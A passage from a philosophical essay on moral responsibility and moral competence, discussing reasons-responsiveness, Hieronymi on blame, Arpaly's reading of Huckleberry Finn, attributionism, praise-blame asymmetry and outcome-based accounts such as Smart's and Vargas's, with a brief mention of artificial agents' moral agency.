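The third step requires a pattern because a single success could be a fluke. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who would have refrained from stealing for some reason, but we would hesitate to call him responsible on that basis. If he would stop only when the shopkeeper wore a green hat, he would not understand how reasons fit together. Someone who understands this can see, for example, that if a small fine is enough reason not to steal, a large one is too.

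The fourth step is much easier to pass. A stricter one might excuse people who know what they should do but are too weak-willed to do it. But *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) discusses an objection by the philosopher Alfred Mele that a single success is not enough here either. A man might have such severe agoraphobia that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. He would react to one sufficient reason, but it seems unfair to blame him for missing a friend's wedding. Brink and Nelkin reject the difference between the two requirements. They also suggest that, when fear interferes with someone doing her duty, one should look at how she copes with fears of a similar kind or strength. The agoraphobic man's escape from a fire would then be weak evidence of whether he could have gone to the wedding.

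### A stolen sandwich

Suppose someone takes another person's sandwich because he is hungry. The table lists different reasons against taking it. The entries are illustrative guesses about a typical agent of each kind, not experimental findings.

| Reason not to take the sandwich | Adult | Four-year-old | Psychopath | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has gone off and would make him ill | Sees the reason and leaves it | Leaves it once someone explains | Sees the reason and leaves it | Leaves it if the smell is bad enough |
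| The owner is watching and will punish him | Sees the reason and leaves it | Sees the reason and usually leaves it | Sees the reason and leaves it | Leaves it if trained |
| The owner starts to cry | Sees the reason and leaves it | Often sees the reason and gives it back | Notices the tears and takes it | May stop, perhaps because crying unsettles it |
| The owner is away and has nothing else to eat, and nobody would find out | Sees the reason, but sometimes takes it | May see the reason if someone explains, but usually takes it | Knows people would call it wrong, and takes it | Takes it |
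| Everyone agreed to equal shares and he has had his, though the owner is not hungry | Sees the reason, but sometimes takes it | Objects when others do this, but rarely when he does | Knows people would call it unfair, and takes it | Takes it |

An adult who takes the sandwich while the owner is away passes the test. She recognises a sensible range of reasons, including moral ones, and the same deliberation would have led her to leave the sandwich if the owner had been crying. She is therefore responsible for taking it, even though she ignored her reason not to.

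The four-year-old recognises some moral reasons, but he misses them when the victim is out of sight or when a rule works against him. It might be fair to blame him a little for ignoring someone's tears, but unfair to blame him for taking more than his share. Fischer and Ravizza's test does not give this answer directly, because it depends on whether his whole pattern of recognising reasons is good enough. Brink and Nelkin's suggestion of comparing similar reasons fits his case better.

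The psychopath leaves the sandwich when he would be punished for taking it, so he passes the fourth step. Whether he passes the third depends on whether knowing what other people call wrong counts as recognising a moral reason. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that psychopathy shows that receptivity and reactivity each have at least two parts. If so, a psychopath's ability to act on a threat is no evidence that he can act on another person's hunger. How much real psychopaths recognise is partly a question for experiments.

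The dog fails Fischer and Ravizza's test because it shows no clear sign of recognising anything as a reason. It may stop when the owner cries, and its distress at the crying may even be a form of concern. But Fischer and Ravizza demand more of an agent's ability to recognise reasons than of its ability to respond to them, so responding to a reason without recognising it is not enough.

### Avoiding the penalty without seeing the point

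The threat of punishment in the second row raises a difficulty for the fairness argument. The psychopath knows that the owner will punish him, and he can avoid this by leaving the sandwich alone, as can a trained dog. If a burden is unfair only when its target had no chance to avoid it, it would be fair to punish both.

Wallace's principle rules this out, because it requires a grasp of the reasons that *support* the demand. The owner's need for lunch supports the demand not to take his sandwich, whereas the threat of punishment only enforces it. But it is not obvious why fairness should require grasping the supporting reasons. A driver who sees no point in a parking rule, but knows about the fine, can hardly call it unfair when she has to pay. Hieronymi (2019) asks the more basic question of why a fair sanction requires an adequate opportunity to avoid it.

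The best answer is probably that blame is more than a penalty. Reproaching someone for taking a sandwich implies that he should have cared about its owner, whereas a parking fine implies nothing about what the driver cares about. If the psychopath could not have cared, the reproach seems misplaced, even if he could easily have avoided it. But this answer relies on whether what the reproach implies is true, and no longer on the burden that blame imposes.

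### Hieronymi's reply

In her 2004 paper, Hieronymi argues that for a large part of blame, all that matters is whether it is true. She agrees that blame hurts in a way that most criticism does not. It is worse to hear that you treated a friend with contempt than that your cooking is bland. She thinks this is because people care so much about relationships of mutual regard. The judgment that someone showed ill will hurts because of what it is about, without any added emotion or penalty.

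She imagines a coworker whose upbringing has made her extremely competitive and insensitive. The coworker constantly puts people down and cannot at present show them proper regard. It pains her that they think she is rude and selfish, but she cannot turn this pain into sensitivity. Suppose you see her humiliate a colleague and judge that she showed disregard for him. A defender of the fairness argument might say this judgment is unfair because she cannot help how she behaves.

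To avoid the unfairness, you would have to stop believing that she showed disregard, but the objection gives you no reason to think that belief is false. Keeping your opinion to yourself or taking care not to watch her in meetings is an action, and can be fair or unfair. But you form a belief by considering whether it is true, and the pain it causes her has no bearing on that. A judgment can be unfair if it is hasty or prejudiced, as when a loan officer relies on a stereotype, but an accurate judgment based on good evidence cannot become unfair because it hurts the person judged.

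One could still say it is unfair that the coworker suffers from your judgment, even if you did nothing unfair in making it. Hieronymi asks whether you would then have to take a harmless pill that made you forget what you saw. She thinks you might have that duty if you had stumbled on a private secret, but not when someone has been openly rude. She compares blame to distrust. Distrusting an unreliable person is not unfair, even though it may be unfair that his childhood made him unreliable.

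Scanlon's account of blame supports a similar reply. As Kelly describes it, blaming a wrongdoer means responding to what her attitudes mean for her relationships. Someone who stops confiding in the coworker is responding to what she is like, and need not be trying to punish her for it. Brink and Nelkin observe that this kind of blame seems to require only attributability. They are interested in accountability, so part of the disagreement is about which responses count as blame.

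### Resentment and punishment

Hieronymi's argument works well for judgments, but resentment seems to be more than a judgment. She replies that resentment reflects several judgments, including that the wrongdoer showed disregard, that the wrong was serious, and that the wrongdoer's will matters. As with beliefs, people do not come to resent someone by deciding that it would be a good idea. Resentment can therefore be inaccurate, but its painfulness cannot make it unfair.

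This does not refute Rosen, because he also thinks inappropriate resentment is inaccurate. He and Hieronymi disagree about what resentment contains. Suppose a woman resents her brother for missing their father's funeral. She may want him to realise what he did without thinking that he deserves to suffer. Rosen could say that realising it would mean feeling guilty, which hurts. But she might want him to realise it and still regret that it has to hurt. Other people do want those they resent to suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that there may be two kinds of resentment, and this seems right. If so, the coworker might be a proper target of the kind that only involves recognising her disregard, but not of the kind that includes wanting her to suffer.

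Fairness can also apply to how people handle their resentment. A mother whose four-year-old bites her may be unable to help noticing that he meant to hurt her, but she can decide whether to dwell on it. If she chooses to go over the bite every evening for a month, that may be unfair to him. Grudges last partly because people keep dwelling on them, and Hieronymi allows that people can have duties to manage their judgments.

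Hieronymi still exempts the child to some extent, because she thinks people do not fully resent children and that resentment collapses if its target turns out to be a "brute". She attributes these exemptions to the wrongdoer's standing, not to the unfairness of resentment. But the coworker cannot do any better than the child, so Hieronymi needs to explain why the coworker's disregard matters more. She says that responsible agents need the abilities required for ordinary relationships between people, which leaves the same gap as Strawson's account. Moral competence might fill that gap, if the child's disregard means less because he does not grasp what he is disregarding. Competence would then matter because it affects what his bite expresses.

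Punishment is different because people choose to do it. Hieronymi accepts that confronting, shunning or punishing someone can be unfair because of the burden it imposes, so the fairness argument is strongest here. Brink and Nelkin would go further, because they think being blameworthy *is* deserving censure and sanction, even if the only appropriate sanction is self-reproach. If they are right, the judgment that an incompetent agent is blameworthy would be false. In *I'll Bet You Think This Blame Is About You* (2018), Hieronymi rejects the underlying assumption that being responsible means deserving certain consequences.

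Whichever view JoJo's prisoners accept, they can correctly judge that he holds their lives in contempt. They may also overthrow him and lock him up to protect themselves. But if they want to make him suffer for what he did, it matters whether he could ever have seen that it was wrong.

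## Views on which good or ill will is enough

Some philosophers think an agent is praiseworthy or blameworthy for the concern, malice or indifference that an act expresses. The agent need not be able to justify the act, and may even believe it is wrong. JoJo's prisoners can see that he holds their lives in contempt, and on these views that is enough for them to blame him.

### Huckleberry Finn

The standard example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a white boy of thirteen or fourteen, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck grew up among people who regard slaves as property, and he agrees with them, so he thinks that by helping Jim he is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. This troubles his conscience so much that he decides to turn Jim in. But when he gets the chance, he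 can't do it, and he lies to protect Jim. He concludes that he is weak and wicked and might as well give up trying to be good, rather than that slavery is wrong.

In "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), Jonathan Bennett described this as a conflict between Huck's sympathy and his bad morality, which his sympathy wins. In *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly takes Bennett to see Huck as merely squeamish, a soft-hearted boy who cannot stand the sight of a man in chains. If squeamishness is his only motive, she thinks Huck deserves no moral praise. His reluctance would be like the human tendency to favour animals with big eyes, and he would be a racist boy who happened to do something good.

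Arpaly prefers another reading, on which Huck is reluctant to betray Jim largely because he has come to see him as a person. On the raft, Huck constantly notices that Jim shares his language, his superstitions and much of his ignorance. He never thinks these observations through, but they lead him to treat Jim more and more as a friend. At one point he even surprises himself by apologising to Jim, which nobody in his society would do to someone they considered less than human. Huck's opinions are racist but his reactions are much less so, which makes him the opposite of people who hold liberal opinions but cross the road when they see someone of another race. Arpaly calls his act a case of "inverse akrasia", which means doing the right thing against one's own best judgment.

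Huck is a reflective agent. He examines his motives at length, and he can give reasons and understand other people's. His case therefore cannot show by itself that an agent without these abilities deserves praise. But it makes the abilities seem less important, because he reached the wrong conclusion when he reflected and deserves praise for acting against it. Anyone who thinks that praise requires the capacity to reflect has to explain why Huck needed this capacity to deserve praise, when on this occasion it only made him more likely to do wrong.

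### Acting for what makes an act right

Arpaly uses Huck to defend a general account of moral worth, which is the extent to which an agent deserves praise or blame for an act. Two people may give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant recommended it. The compassionate donor deserves more praise, even though both gifts do the same amount of good.

Kant's example was a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. It seems to be an accident that he does the right thing. Arpaly argues that he would deserve no moral credit even if an invisible hand made the pursuit of profit always lead to right acts, so she doesn't think the motive's unreliability is what makes it an accident. She compares him to someone who reads Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal. The grocer is not attracted by what makes fair pricing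 right, just as this reader is not attracted by what makes the novel fine.

According to Arpaly, an agent is praiseworthy for doing the right thing if she does it for the reasons that make it right. Julia Markovits defended a similar view in 2010. *From duty for the right reasons* reports her view that an act has moral worth exactly when the agent's reasons for doing it are those that make it right. If an act is right because it saves people's lives, the agent must do it to save their lives, but she need not be thinking about what morality requires.

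A person can do the right thing because they *think* it is right and still deserve no praise. Arpaly imagines Ron, a Jewish extremist who believes that killing Jews is wrong but that killing people in general is not. Ron would love to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He is correct that he should not kill her, but he deserves no praise, because her ethnicity has nothing to do with why it would be wrong. Ron mistakes a racist reason for a moral one, whereas Huck responds to a moral reason that he mistakes for weakness.

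Arpaly adds that an agent deserves more praise the deeper her concern is. Someone who donates on a Sunday morning because a charity happened to ring and her credit card was near the bed deserves a little praise, but someone who keeps helping others while severely depressed deserves much more. The best evidence of deep concern is what a person notices, what upsets her and how much it takes to stop her. Depth of concern differs from strength of feeling, since a thirsty person may feel her desire for a drink more intensely than her love for her friends. Deep concern also doesn't require a conscious commitment to any principle.

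This explains why Huck deserves more credit than Joseph Goebbels would for a similar act. Goebbels's diaries show that he sometimes felt compassion for the victims of the Nazis, which he considered a weakness and easily overcame. Arpaly supposes that one evening Goebbels is too tired to resist this compassion and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acts for the same reason as Huck, his concern is so shallow that he deserves hardly any praise.

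Blame can rest on either ill will or a lack of good will. Suppose Jeanne tells Joseph to shut up, and it hurts him. If she grew up where everyone says this and nobody minds, she has hurt him by accident. If she is letting off steam after a long day and ignores the obvious fact that it will hurt him, she shows a lack of good will. If she says it because she enjoys making people suffer, she shows ill will, and Arpaly thinks she is even more to blame.

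### Does Huck do the right thing by accident?

Arpaly denies the grocer credit because he does the right thing by accident. Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, makes the same complaint about Huck. Her argument is roughly this:

1. An act has no moral worth if the agent does the right thing by accident.
2. An agent does a certain kind of thing by accident if she has no idea that her act is of that kind.
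3. Huck has no idea that helping Jim is right.
4. Therefore, Huck does the right thing by accident, and his act has no moral worth.

Johnson King contrasts Huck with Finn, the stormtrooper in *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* who rescues a prisoner "because it's the right thing to do". She thinks an act has moral worth only if the agent tries to act rightly and succeeds. In *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, Sliwa (2016) argues that the agent must also know that the act is right.

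Johnson King uses an example to show that a right act done from a good motive can still be right by accident. She imagines promising to watch a friend perform at a coffee shop at six on Wednesday, then forgetting about it. At six she wants a coffee, and she chooses that shop because it gives most of its profits to charity. When she walks in and sees her friend playing, she realises with relief that she has kept her promise.

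Arpaly and Markovits can agree with her about this case. The shop's donations moved her to go, but her promise made it her duty. If she had promised to be at the library instead, she would still have gone for coffee. Huck's motive is much more closely connected to what makes his act right. If he had found Miss Watson's lost boat instead of Jim, he would presumably have given it back, because he would not have seen a boat as a person.

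The second premise is therefore the weak point in the argument. A three-year-old who says "two mice" and not "two mouses" may have no idea that she is speaking grammatically, but she doesn't do so by accident, because she has learned how the word works. Johnson King could reply that the child does not deliberately speak grammatically. That is true, but people can do something without meaning to and still not do it by accident. Cunningham defends a view of this sort, on which credit for doing the right thing depends on knowing how to respond to reasons.

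This reply has to appeal to more than reliability, since the grocer guided by an invisible hand is perfectly reliable. Huck has to be sensitive to whatever makes it right to help Jim. Johnson King complains that Arpaly and Markovits are vague about what this is, referring only to Jim's "personhood" or his value as a fellow human being. Huck might instead be responding to the fact that Jim is his friend. One test is whether he would have lied to protect a runaway he had just met. If not, he may deserve credit for his loyalty but less for respecting Jim as a person.

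It was also partly luck that Huck met Jim. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) distinguish whether it is an accident that an agent's motive produced a right act from whether it is an accident that *this agent* did the right thing. Huck might well have turned Jim in without their weeks together on the raft, so his good deed may be an accident in the second sense. But most people owe their better qualities partly to the company they have kept, and they usually still get credit for what they do.

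Johnson King also thinks philosophers have been unfair to people who want to do what is right. Ron acts on a terrible view of what is right, but someone who cares about a feature that makes acts right, such as fairness, can have an equally terrible view of what is fair.

She does allow that someone can be praiseworthy in some ways while falling short in others. So Huck could deserve praise for caring about Jim, even if he deserves none for doing the right thing. This makes her view less unfavorable to non-reflective agents than it first appears. An agent with no idea of right and wrong could never have tried to act rightly, but it might still deserve some praise for an intentional kindness.

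In a later paper with the same main title, Arpaly rejects the compromise that caring about rightness itself and caring about what makes an act right can both give right acts moral worth. She argues that if one of these motives does, the other does not. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, think that wrong acts support the opposite conclusion, that more than one kind of motivation can matter. This seems plausible for blame at least. One vandal might smash a couple's window to upset them, and another for the thrill of doing wrong. Both seem to be acting from bad motives.

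### Attributionism and Levy's criticism

T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert hold that blame is appropriate if what someone does reflects her judgments about other people or attitudes towards them. Levy (2005) named this view attributionism in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. The name is slightly misleading because attributionists think that meeting the conditions for attributability is enough for accountability too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. They therefore deny that a terrible upbringing, or an inability to see that an act is wrong, is an excuse in itself.

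Scanlon's reason is that someone who cannot see why injuring you counts against an act still judges that it doesn't. Talbert reaches the same conclusion by treating blame as protest. Smith focuses on what people do not choose. She once forgot a close friend's birthday, and both of them felt she owed an apology. She did not choose to forget, but forgetting could still show how much the friend mattered to her.

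Levy thinks that responsibility requires control, and that people control only what they know they are doing. He accepts that attributionists can identify bad attitudes, but he distinguishes having a bad attitude from being to blame for it. He sets punishment aside and asks only whether reactive attitudes such as resentment are justified.

He also doubts that Smith's apology shows she was responsible. If someone treads on your foot on a crowded train and says "Sorry, I lost my balance", she is telling you that it wasn't her fault. Smith may have been doing something similar when she explained how busy she had been. That excuse is believable for one forgotten birthday in a hectic week, but would be much less so for a man who forgets his wife's birthday every year but always remembers his boss's.

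The case of Phineas Gage, who became unreliable and antisocial after his brain injury, raises a harder problem. Scanlon thinks a temporary change of character caused by brain damage does not reflect on the person, but a permanent one does if the person does not reject the new attitudes. Levy imagines a neuroscientist who removes part of a man's brain, which makes him vicious, and stores the tissue in her fridge. On Scanlon's view, the man is not to blame for what he does in the meantime if she soon puts the tissue back, but he is to blame for the same acts if the fridge breaks down and she can't. Levy says a person's responsibility surely cannot depend on whether a fridge breaks down.

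Attributionists could avoid this result by dropping the permanence requirement. Arpaly points out that a concern can be deep without being long-lived, as when a teacher reads a book and suddenly comes to care about his students. Likewise, the man's malice might be his own for as long as he has it, whatever happens to the fridge. But then he would be to blame as soon as he leaves the operating table. Many people would rather agree with Levy that he is now a bad man through no fault of his own.

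Levy's other main argument is that people can flout only those moral requirements that they grasp. Suppose that plants can be harmed in some way that matters morally, but nobody knows this. A woman who picks a rose harms it, but she isn't flouting any moral requirement. Levy says the same of a psychopath who cannot grasp that hurting people counts against an act. But the psychopath knows that he is hurting someone, while the woman doesn't know that she is doing any harm, so picking the rose reveals nothing about her attitude to harm. A closer comparison would be a woman who learns that roses suffer and goes on picking them because their suffering means nothing to her, and it is not obvious that she would be innocent.

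Levy is right that people can find fault with someone without blaming him. A man may be a bad singer, or even bad company, without being to blame for it. Contempt is harder to treat as a fault without blame, because it is directed at another person, who has a reason to mind it. But this helps attributionists only if the agent holds someone in contempt. An agent that has no idea that other people matter may be incapable of contempt and merely fail to care about them.

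### How much understanding does good or ill will require?

Arpaly doesn't think dogs are morally responsible, though her account might seem to include them, since a dog could be moved by someone's distress without having any thoughts about morality. Delon argues that anyone who accepts this kind of view and thinks that animals act for moral reasons will find it hard to deny that they are responsible. In a passage from her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted by Nailer (2022) in *Moral Agency*, Arpaly discusses a child who is upset because her dog has destroyed her favourite toy dinosaur. A parent might explain that the dog does not understand "mine", "favourite" or "dinosaur". Arpaly thinks that a dog is similarly unable to grasp or even track what matters morally, such as increasing utility, respecting persons or friendship. Huck couldn't explain respect for persons either, but he tracks it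 well enough to apologise to Jim.

Nailer thinks an agent needs much less. He agrees with Arpaly that good will depends on what an agent wants, and asks what a desire must be about to count as moral. He imagines a thermostat that keeps an egg warm enough to hatch. Even if it measured the chick's temperature, its "desire" for a certain temperature would not be moral concern. A father who worries about his daughter's fever is different because he cares about her suffering. Nailer argues that all concern for other people's welfare, autonomy or fair treatment involves a desire about mental states, such as their pain, their decisions or what they care about.

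Nailer concludes that the ability to have desires about others' mental states is both necessary and sufficient for "basic moral agency". A basic moral agent can deserve praise and blame, meaning only that it can be good or bad in a way that others can correctly judge. It need not be able to justify its acts or try to become better. Those abilities belong to "flexible moral agency", which he thinks develops no earlier than about age three and a half, whereas basic moral agency develops at about eighteen months. He suspects that a few other species have basic moral agency, but he doubts that dogs do, because they probably cannot think about others' minds. Arpaly also excludes dogs, but her reason is that they cannot track what matters morally.

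Nailer's condition may be too weak. A creature could want a rival to believe that some food is elsewhere, yet be unmoved by how anyone feels. It would count as a basic moral agent because it has desires about another's mental states, but it would be as incapable of compassion as the thermostat. The ability to think about other minds seems to be enough for good will only if the agent can also care about how others feel.

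Nailer needs something like this himself. A baby who ignores another baby's crying shows no good will, but he does not want to blame her. He says agents are to blame for a lack of good will only if they can act from it. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023), in *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, report a similar idea from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson, that a poor quality of will means caring less than is required. Presumably nothing is required of an agent that cannot care at all.

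These views therefore do not entirely remove the requirement of moral competence. Blaming an agent for indifference requires knowing that it could have cared, even if it could not have understood why it should. Blaming an agent for malice does not require this, because an agent that hurts someone in order to make her suffer has already shown ill will. On Nailer's account, a four-year-old who bites another child just to see him cry is to blame, at least in the limited sense that it was bad of him to bite.

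### Does praise require less than blame?

Philosophers have written much less about praise than about blame, a gap that Johnson King (2025) sets out to fill in *Praiseworthiness*. Many assume that praise and blame require the same capacities. In *Huck vs. Jojo*, Faraci and Shoemaker describe two thoughts philosophers have had about these characters. One is that people are not responsible if their childhood deprived them of moral knowledge. The other is that anything that excuses an agent from blame also rules out praise. Together, these imply that Huck deserves no credit for saving Jim.

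Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin avoid this conclusion by denying that praise and blame are symmetrical. They hold that a responsible agent must be able to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who does so has this ability, and she deserves praise even if she could not have done otherwise. As Wolf observed in "Asymmetrical Freedom" (1980), we praise a man when we say he couldn't hurt a fly. Someone who does wrong may lack the ability, and she is not to blame if she could not have seen any reason to refrain.

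Suppose the elderly sister with dementia, who can no longer examine her motives but takes her nurse's hand when the nurse cries, also cannot keep in mind anyone who is out of sight. While her roommate is out, she throws away the roommate's wedding photographs to make space on a shelf. Wolf and Nelkin seem to reach the right verdict on both acts. They could praise her for comforting the nurse, since she did it because the nurse was upset, but they would not blame her for throwing away the photographs, because she could not have seen that anyone would mind.

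However, the asymmetry is not enough to justify the praise. Wolf and Nelkin require the same ability for praise as for blame, and add only that a praiseworthy agent proves she has it by using it. If the ability includes recognising reasons as reasons, or stepping back from one's desires as Brink and Nelkin require, then comforting the nurse does not prove that the sister has it. She deserves praise only if being moved by the nurse's distress is enough, as Arpaly holds. So Wolf and Nelkin's view justifies praising non-reflective agents only when combined with a view like Arpaly's.

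Praise does the sister no harm, while undeserved blame would be unfair. This difference shows that nobody has a reason to complain about the praise, but not that she deserves it. People congratulate babies for burping without thinking the babies deserve it. In some ways praise is harder to earn than blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that small wrongs can deserve blame, but minimal decency does not seem to deserve praise. Nailer notes that a person can be to blame for forgetting a promise, whereas nobody deserves praise for doing good unintentionally.

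Arpaly can reach the same verdicts without any asymmetry, because the sister showed good will to the nurse and neither malice nor indifference to her roommate. The views diverge over malice. If the sister pinched her roommate because she enjoyed seeing her cry, Arpaly's account would imply that she is to blame. Wolf's and Nelkin's accounts would imply this only if she could have seen the crying as a reason to stop. She probably could have, since the nurse's crying moved her to help. In general, an agent that helps people because they are suffering can probably also refrain from hurting them for the same reason. It is more likely to miss the reason against a harm when the victim is absent, or when the reason concerns something like property or a promise. The sister may therefore be to blame for the pinch, though not for the photographs.

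## Views that judge by outcomes or by what blame achieves

The sister with dementia may not be to blame for throwing away her roommate's photographs, but the roommate has still lost them. Some philosophers start from results like this and give much less weight to what the agent meant or understood. Their approach looks promising for anyone who wants to count non-reflective agents as responsible, because a dog can do as much harm as an adult. It includes three claims that people often confuse: an act may be wrong because of its results, an agent may be responsible for results as well as for acts, and blaming someone may be worthwhile because of what the blame achieves. Only the claim about blame offers a theory of who is responsible.

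### Judging acts and traits by their results

According to classical utilitarianism, an act is right if nothing else the agent could have done would have led to more happiness overall, regardless of what the agent understands. If a dog pulls a child out of a river, it has probably done the best thing it could, so a utilitarian can say that it acted rightly. Regan thought the harm a dog does is no more a wrong than the harm done by a falling branch. A utilitarian can reply that the dog, unlike the branch, could have done something else.

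The answer establishes less than it seems to, because calling an act "wrong" in this sense doesn't criticize the agent. The word applies even to the woman who flipped a switch with no reason to expect an explosion. John Stuart Mill used it more strictly. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he said that we call an act wrong only if we think the person ought to be punished for it, even if only by a bad conscience. On Mill's usage, we cannot tell whether a dog's bite was wrong until we know whether the dog is an appropriate target for punishment.

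Julia Driver also judges character by its results. In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), she argues that a character trait is a moral virtue if it systematically does more good than harm, whatever its owner understands about it. She thinks some virtues depend on ignorance, contrary to Aristotle, who thought that a virtuous person has to know what she is doing and choose it for its own sake. Her best-known example is modesty. On her account, a modest scientist sincerely underrates the importance of her discovery, while one who knows how important it was but plays it down is only being tactful. Driver counts the modest scientist's mistake as a virtue because it prevents a good deal of envy.

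Driver's general account does not depend on her claim that modesty requires a mistake, which many philosophers deny because someone could know her own worth and not make much of it. The account gives a dog's owner a straightforward reason to call the dog's patience with toddlers a virtue, if a dog's temperament counts as character. It also conflicts with Korsgaard's claim that moral evaluation applies only to principles that an agent has adopted.

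Driver imagines a species, the Mutors, whose children live much longer if someone beats them severely at a particular age. Some Mutors have an intense desire to beat children of that age, and on her account this desire is a virtue because it benefits the children. If these Mutors care only about the beating and not about the child, Arpaly would give them no credit for it. Driver and Arpaly could both be right, because a trait can be beneficial even if its owner deserves no praise for it.

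Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders make this separation explicit in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), which defends a "mindless morality" for software agents. On their view, such an agent is good if everything it does stays within a certain threshold and evil if anything it does crosses it, even if the agent has no mind and is not responsible for anything. They compare it to a search-and-rescue dog, which saves lives but treats the work as a game. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, reserves moral agency for agents capable of moral cognition, which he thinks responsibility also requires. He allows that great apes probably have free will, because they pursue goals, choose between alternatives and control what they do. But he thinks animals largely lack moral cognition, so their free will does not make them responsible. Floridi and Sanders disagree with List about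 what to call a moral agent, but none of them thinks that good or bad results can make an agent responsible. List leaves open how much moral cognition is enough, and whether being moved by another's distress would count.

### Responsibility for outcomes

People are often responsible for what their acts bring about, as well as for the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio: an agent who is responsible for something is also responsible for an outcome it causes, as long as she meets the relevant conditions on knowledge. Suppose a woman leaves her gate open although she knows that her dog bites strangers, and the dog bites the postman. She is responsible for the bite because she is responsible for leaving the gate open, this led to the bite, and she could have foreseen it. If she merely forgot to shut the gate, that is an omission,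 and some philosophers doubt that omissions can cause anything. But it may be enough that the postman would not have been bitten if she had shut it.

Now suppose the wound becomes infected. Sartorio's principle extends responsibility from an act to its effects, so it can make the dog responsible for the infection only if the dog is already responsible for the bite. The amount of harm a dog causes is therefore no evidence that it is responsible for any of that harm.

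Andrew Khoury denies that outcomes add anything to blameworthiness. Suppose a neighbour is just as careless with an equally fierce dog, but it happens to sleep through the postman's visit. Only luck separates her from the first woman. Khoury argues that people can be blameworthy only for what *makes* them blameworthy, which is the moral quality of their willing. On his view, the two women are equally to blame, and the first is not to blame for the bite. Sartorio's principle implies that the first woman has more to answer for, though one could accept this and still think she is no worse a person than her neighbour. Khoury and Sartorio both assume that the first woman's carelessness is already blameworthy, and disagree only about whether the bite adds to her blame.

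Outcomes can be a poor guide to blame even when they are terrible. In the Second World War, the Allies destroyed Dresden with far more bombers than they needed, so each pilot could plausibly say that his bombs made no difference. Christopher Kutz concludes that we should judge the pilots by the intentions with which they took part, not by what each caused. Others reply that someone can contribute to an outcome even if it would have happened without them. The same puzzle about causes arises when a flock of geese brings down an airliner, since one goose fewer might not have saved the plane, but nobody tries to divide blame among the geese.

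### Smart's account and the stolen chops

Strawson's optimists used results more radically, to decide who is responsible at all. Moritz Schlick, a leading logical positivist, wrote in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking whom to punish or reward so that these can "achieve their goal". He thought the goal was to give people better motives, and that civilised people should no longer defend punishment as retaliation for the past.

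J. J. C. Smart gave the best-known version of this view in "Free Will, Praise and Blame" (1961). He distinguished blame from what he called dispraise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to dispraise someone is to grade her as a member of a kind, as one might grade an apple. Blaming her also ascribes responsibility to her, which for Smart means only that she would have behaved differently if she had had a motive to. In his example, a schoolboy, Tommy, has not done his homework. Threatening Tommy is pointless if he is too stupid to do the work, but if he is lazy, a threat may well succeed, and it makes sense to blame him.

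This account explains many ordinary excuses without mentioning moral understanding. If someone pushes a man onto your foot, the man is excused because no motive could have kept him off it. But the account also seems to make animals responsible. Campbell (1951) raised this objection against Schlick in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, ten years before Smart's paper. He imagines a dog that runs off with the chops meant for its master's lunch. Punishing the dog can improve its motives the next time, so Schlick's theory implies that the dog is morally responsible. Campbell thinks plainly nobody believes this. Smart's version has the same problem, since the owner can grade the dog as bad, and the dog would have left the chops alone if it had expected a scolding.

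Campbell thinks people excuse the dog because they suppose it "couldn't help it", since its theft was just a link in a chain of causes. He holds that a responsible agent must be free to break such chains. But someone who believes that human choices are also links in the chain will still blame a burglar and not the dog. A likelier explanation is that the burglar, unlike the dog, knows the chops belong to somebody and that this counts against taking them.

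Campbell adds cases in which Schlick's theory goes wrong about human beings. We hold dead people responsible for what they did, although nobody can now improve their motives. We might also punish a sincere but muddled man who does great harm out of a sense of duty, because we want him to stop, while admiring his willingness to suffer for it. Campbell considers the reply that blame could have influenced the dead while they were alive, but doubts that it is available to Schlick, whose theory is about controlling future behaviour. Smart can use it more easily, since he asks what a person would have done with a different motive. But the reply does not help with the dog, which is alive and easy to influence.

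Smart could accept that the dog is responsible. He thought ordinary talk about responsibility was full of confusion about free will, so he might not mind departing from it. But then "responsible" would mean little more than "trainable", and no one disputes that dogs are trainable. R. Jay Wallace objects that Smart leaves out the attitudes involved in blame, which are responses to what a particular person did. A theory based only on the effects of blame has to include its effects on everyone it might influence, so in exceptional cases it may imply that we should treat someone as guilty when we know he is innocent.

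Smart might instead exclude the dog by requiring that a responsible agent be able to change because she sees the point of the blame, and not just because she wants to avoid it. This would give the right answer about the chops, but it would require the understanding that his account had seemed not to need.

### Vargas on cultivating agency

Manuel Vargas also justifies blame by its effects, but he counts different effects. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), he argues that the practice of holding people responsible is worth having because, over time, it makes people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a justification of the general system, so each instance of blame does not have to do good by itself. People can blame the dead as part of a practice that teaches the living what matters. They should not blame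 someone they know to be innocent, because a practice that allowed this would hardly teach anyone to pay attention to right and wrong.

Vargas also avoids the conclusion that the dog is responsible. He holds that a responsible agent must be able to detect the relevant moral considerations and govern herself by them. He thinks this ability depends on circumstances, so a person may have it at her desk and lose it in a panic. Scolding the dog may stop it from stealing chops again, but it does not make the dog any better at recognising that the chops belong to someone else.

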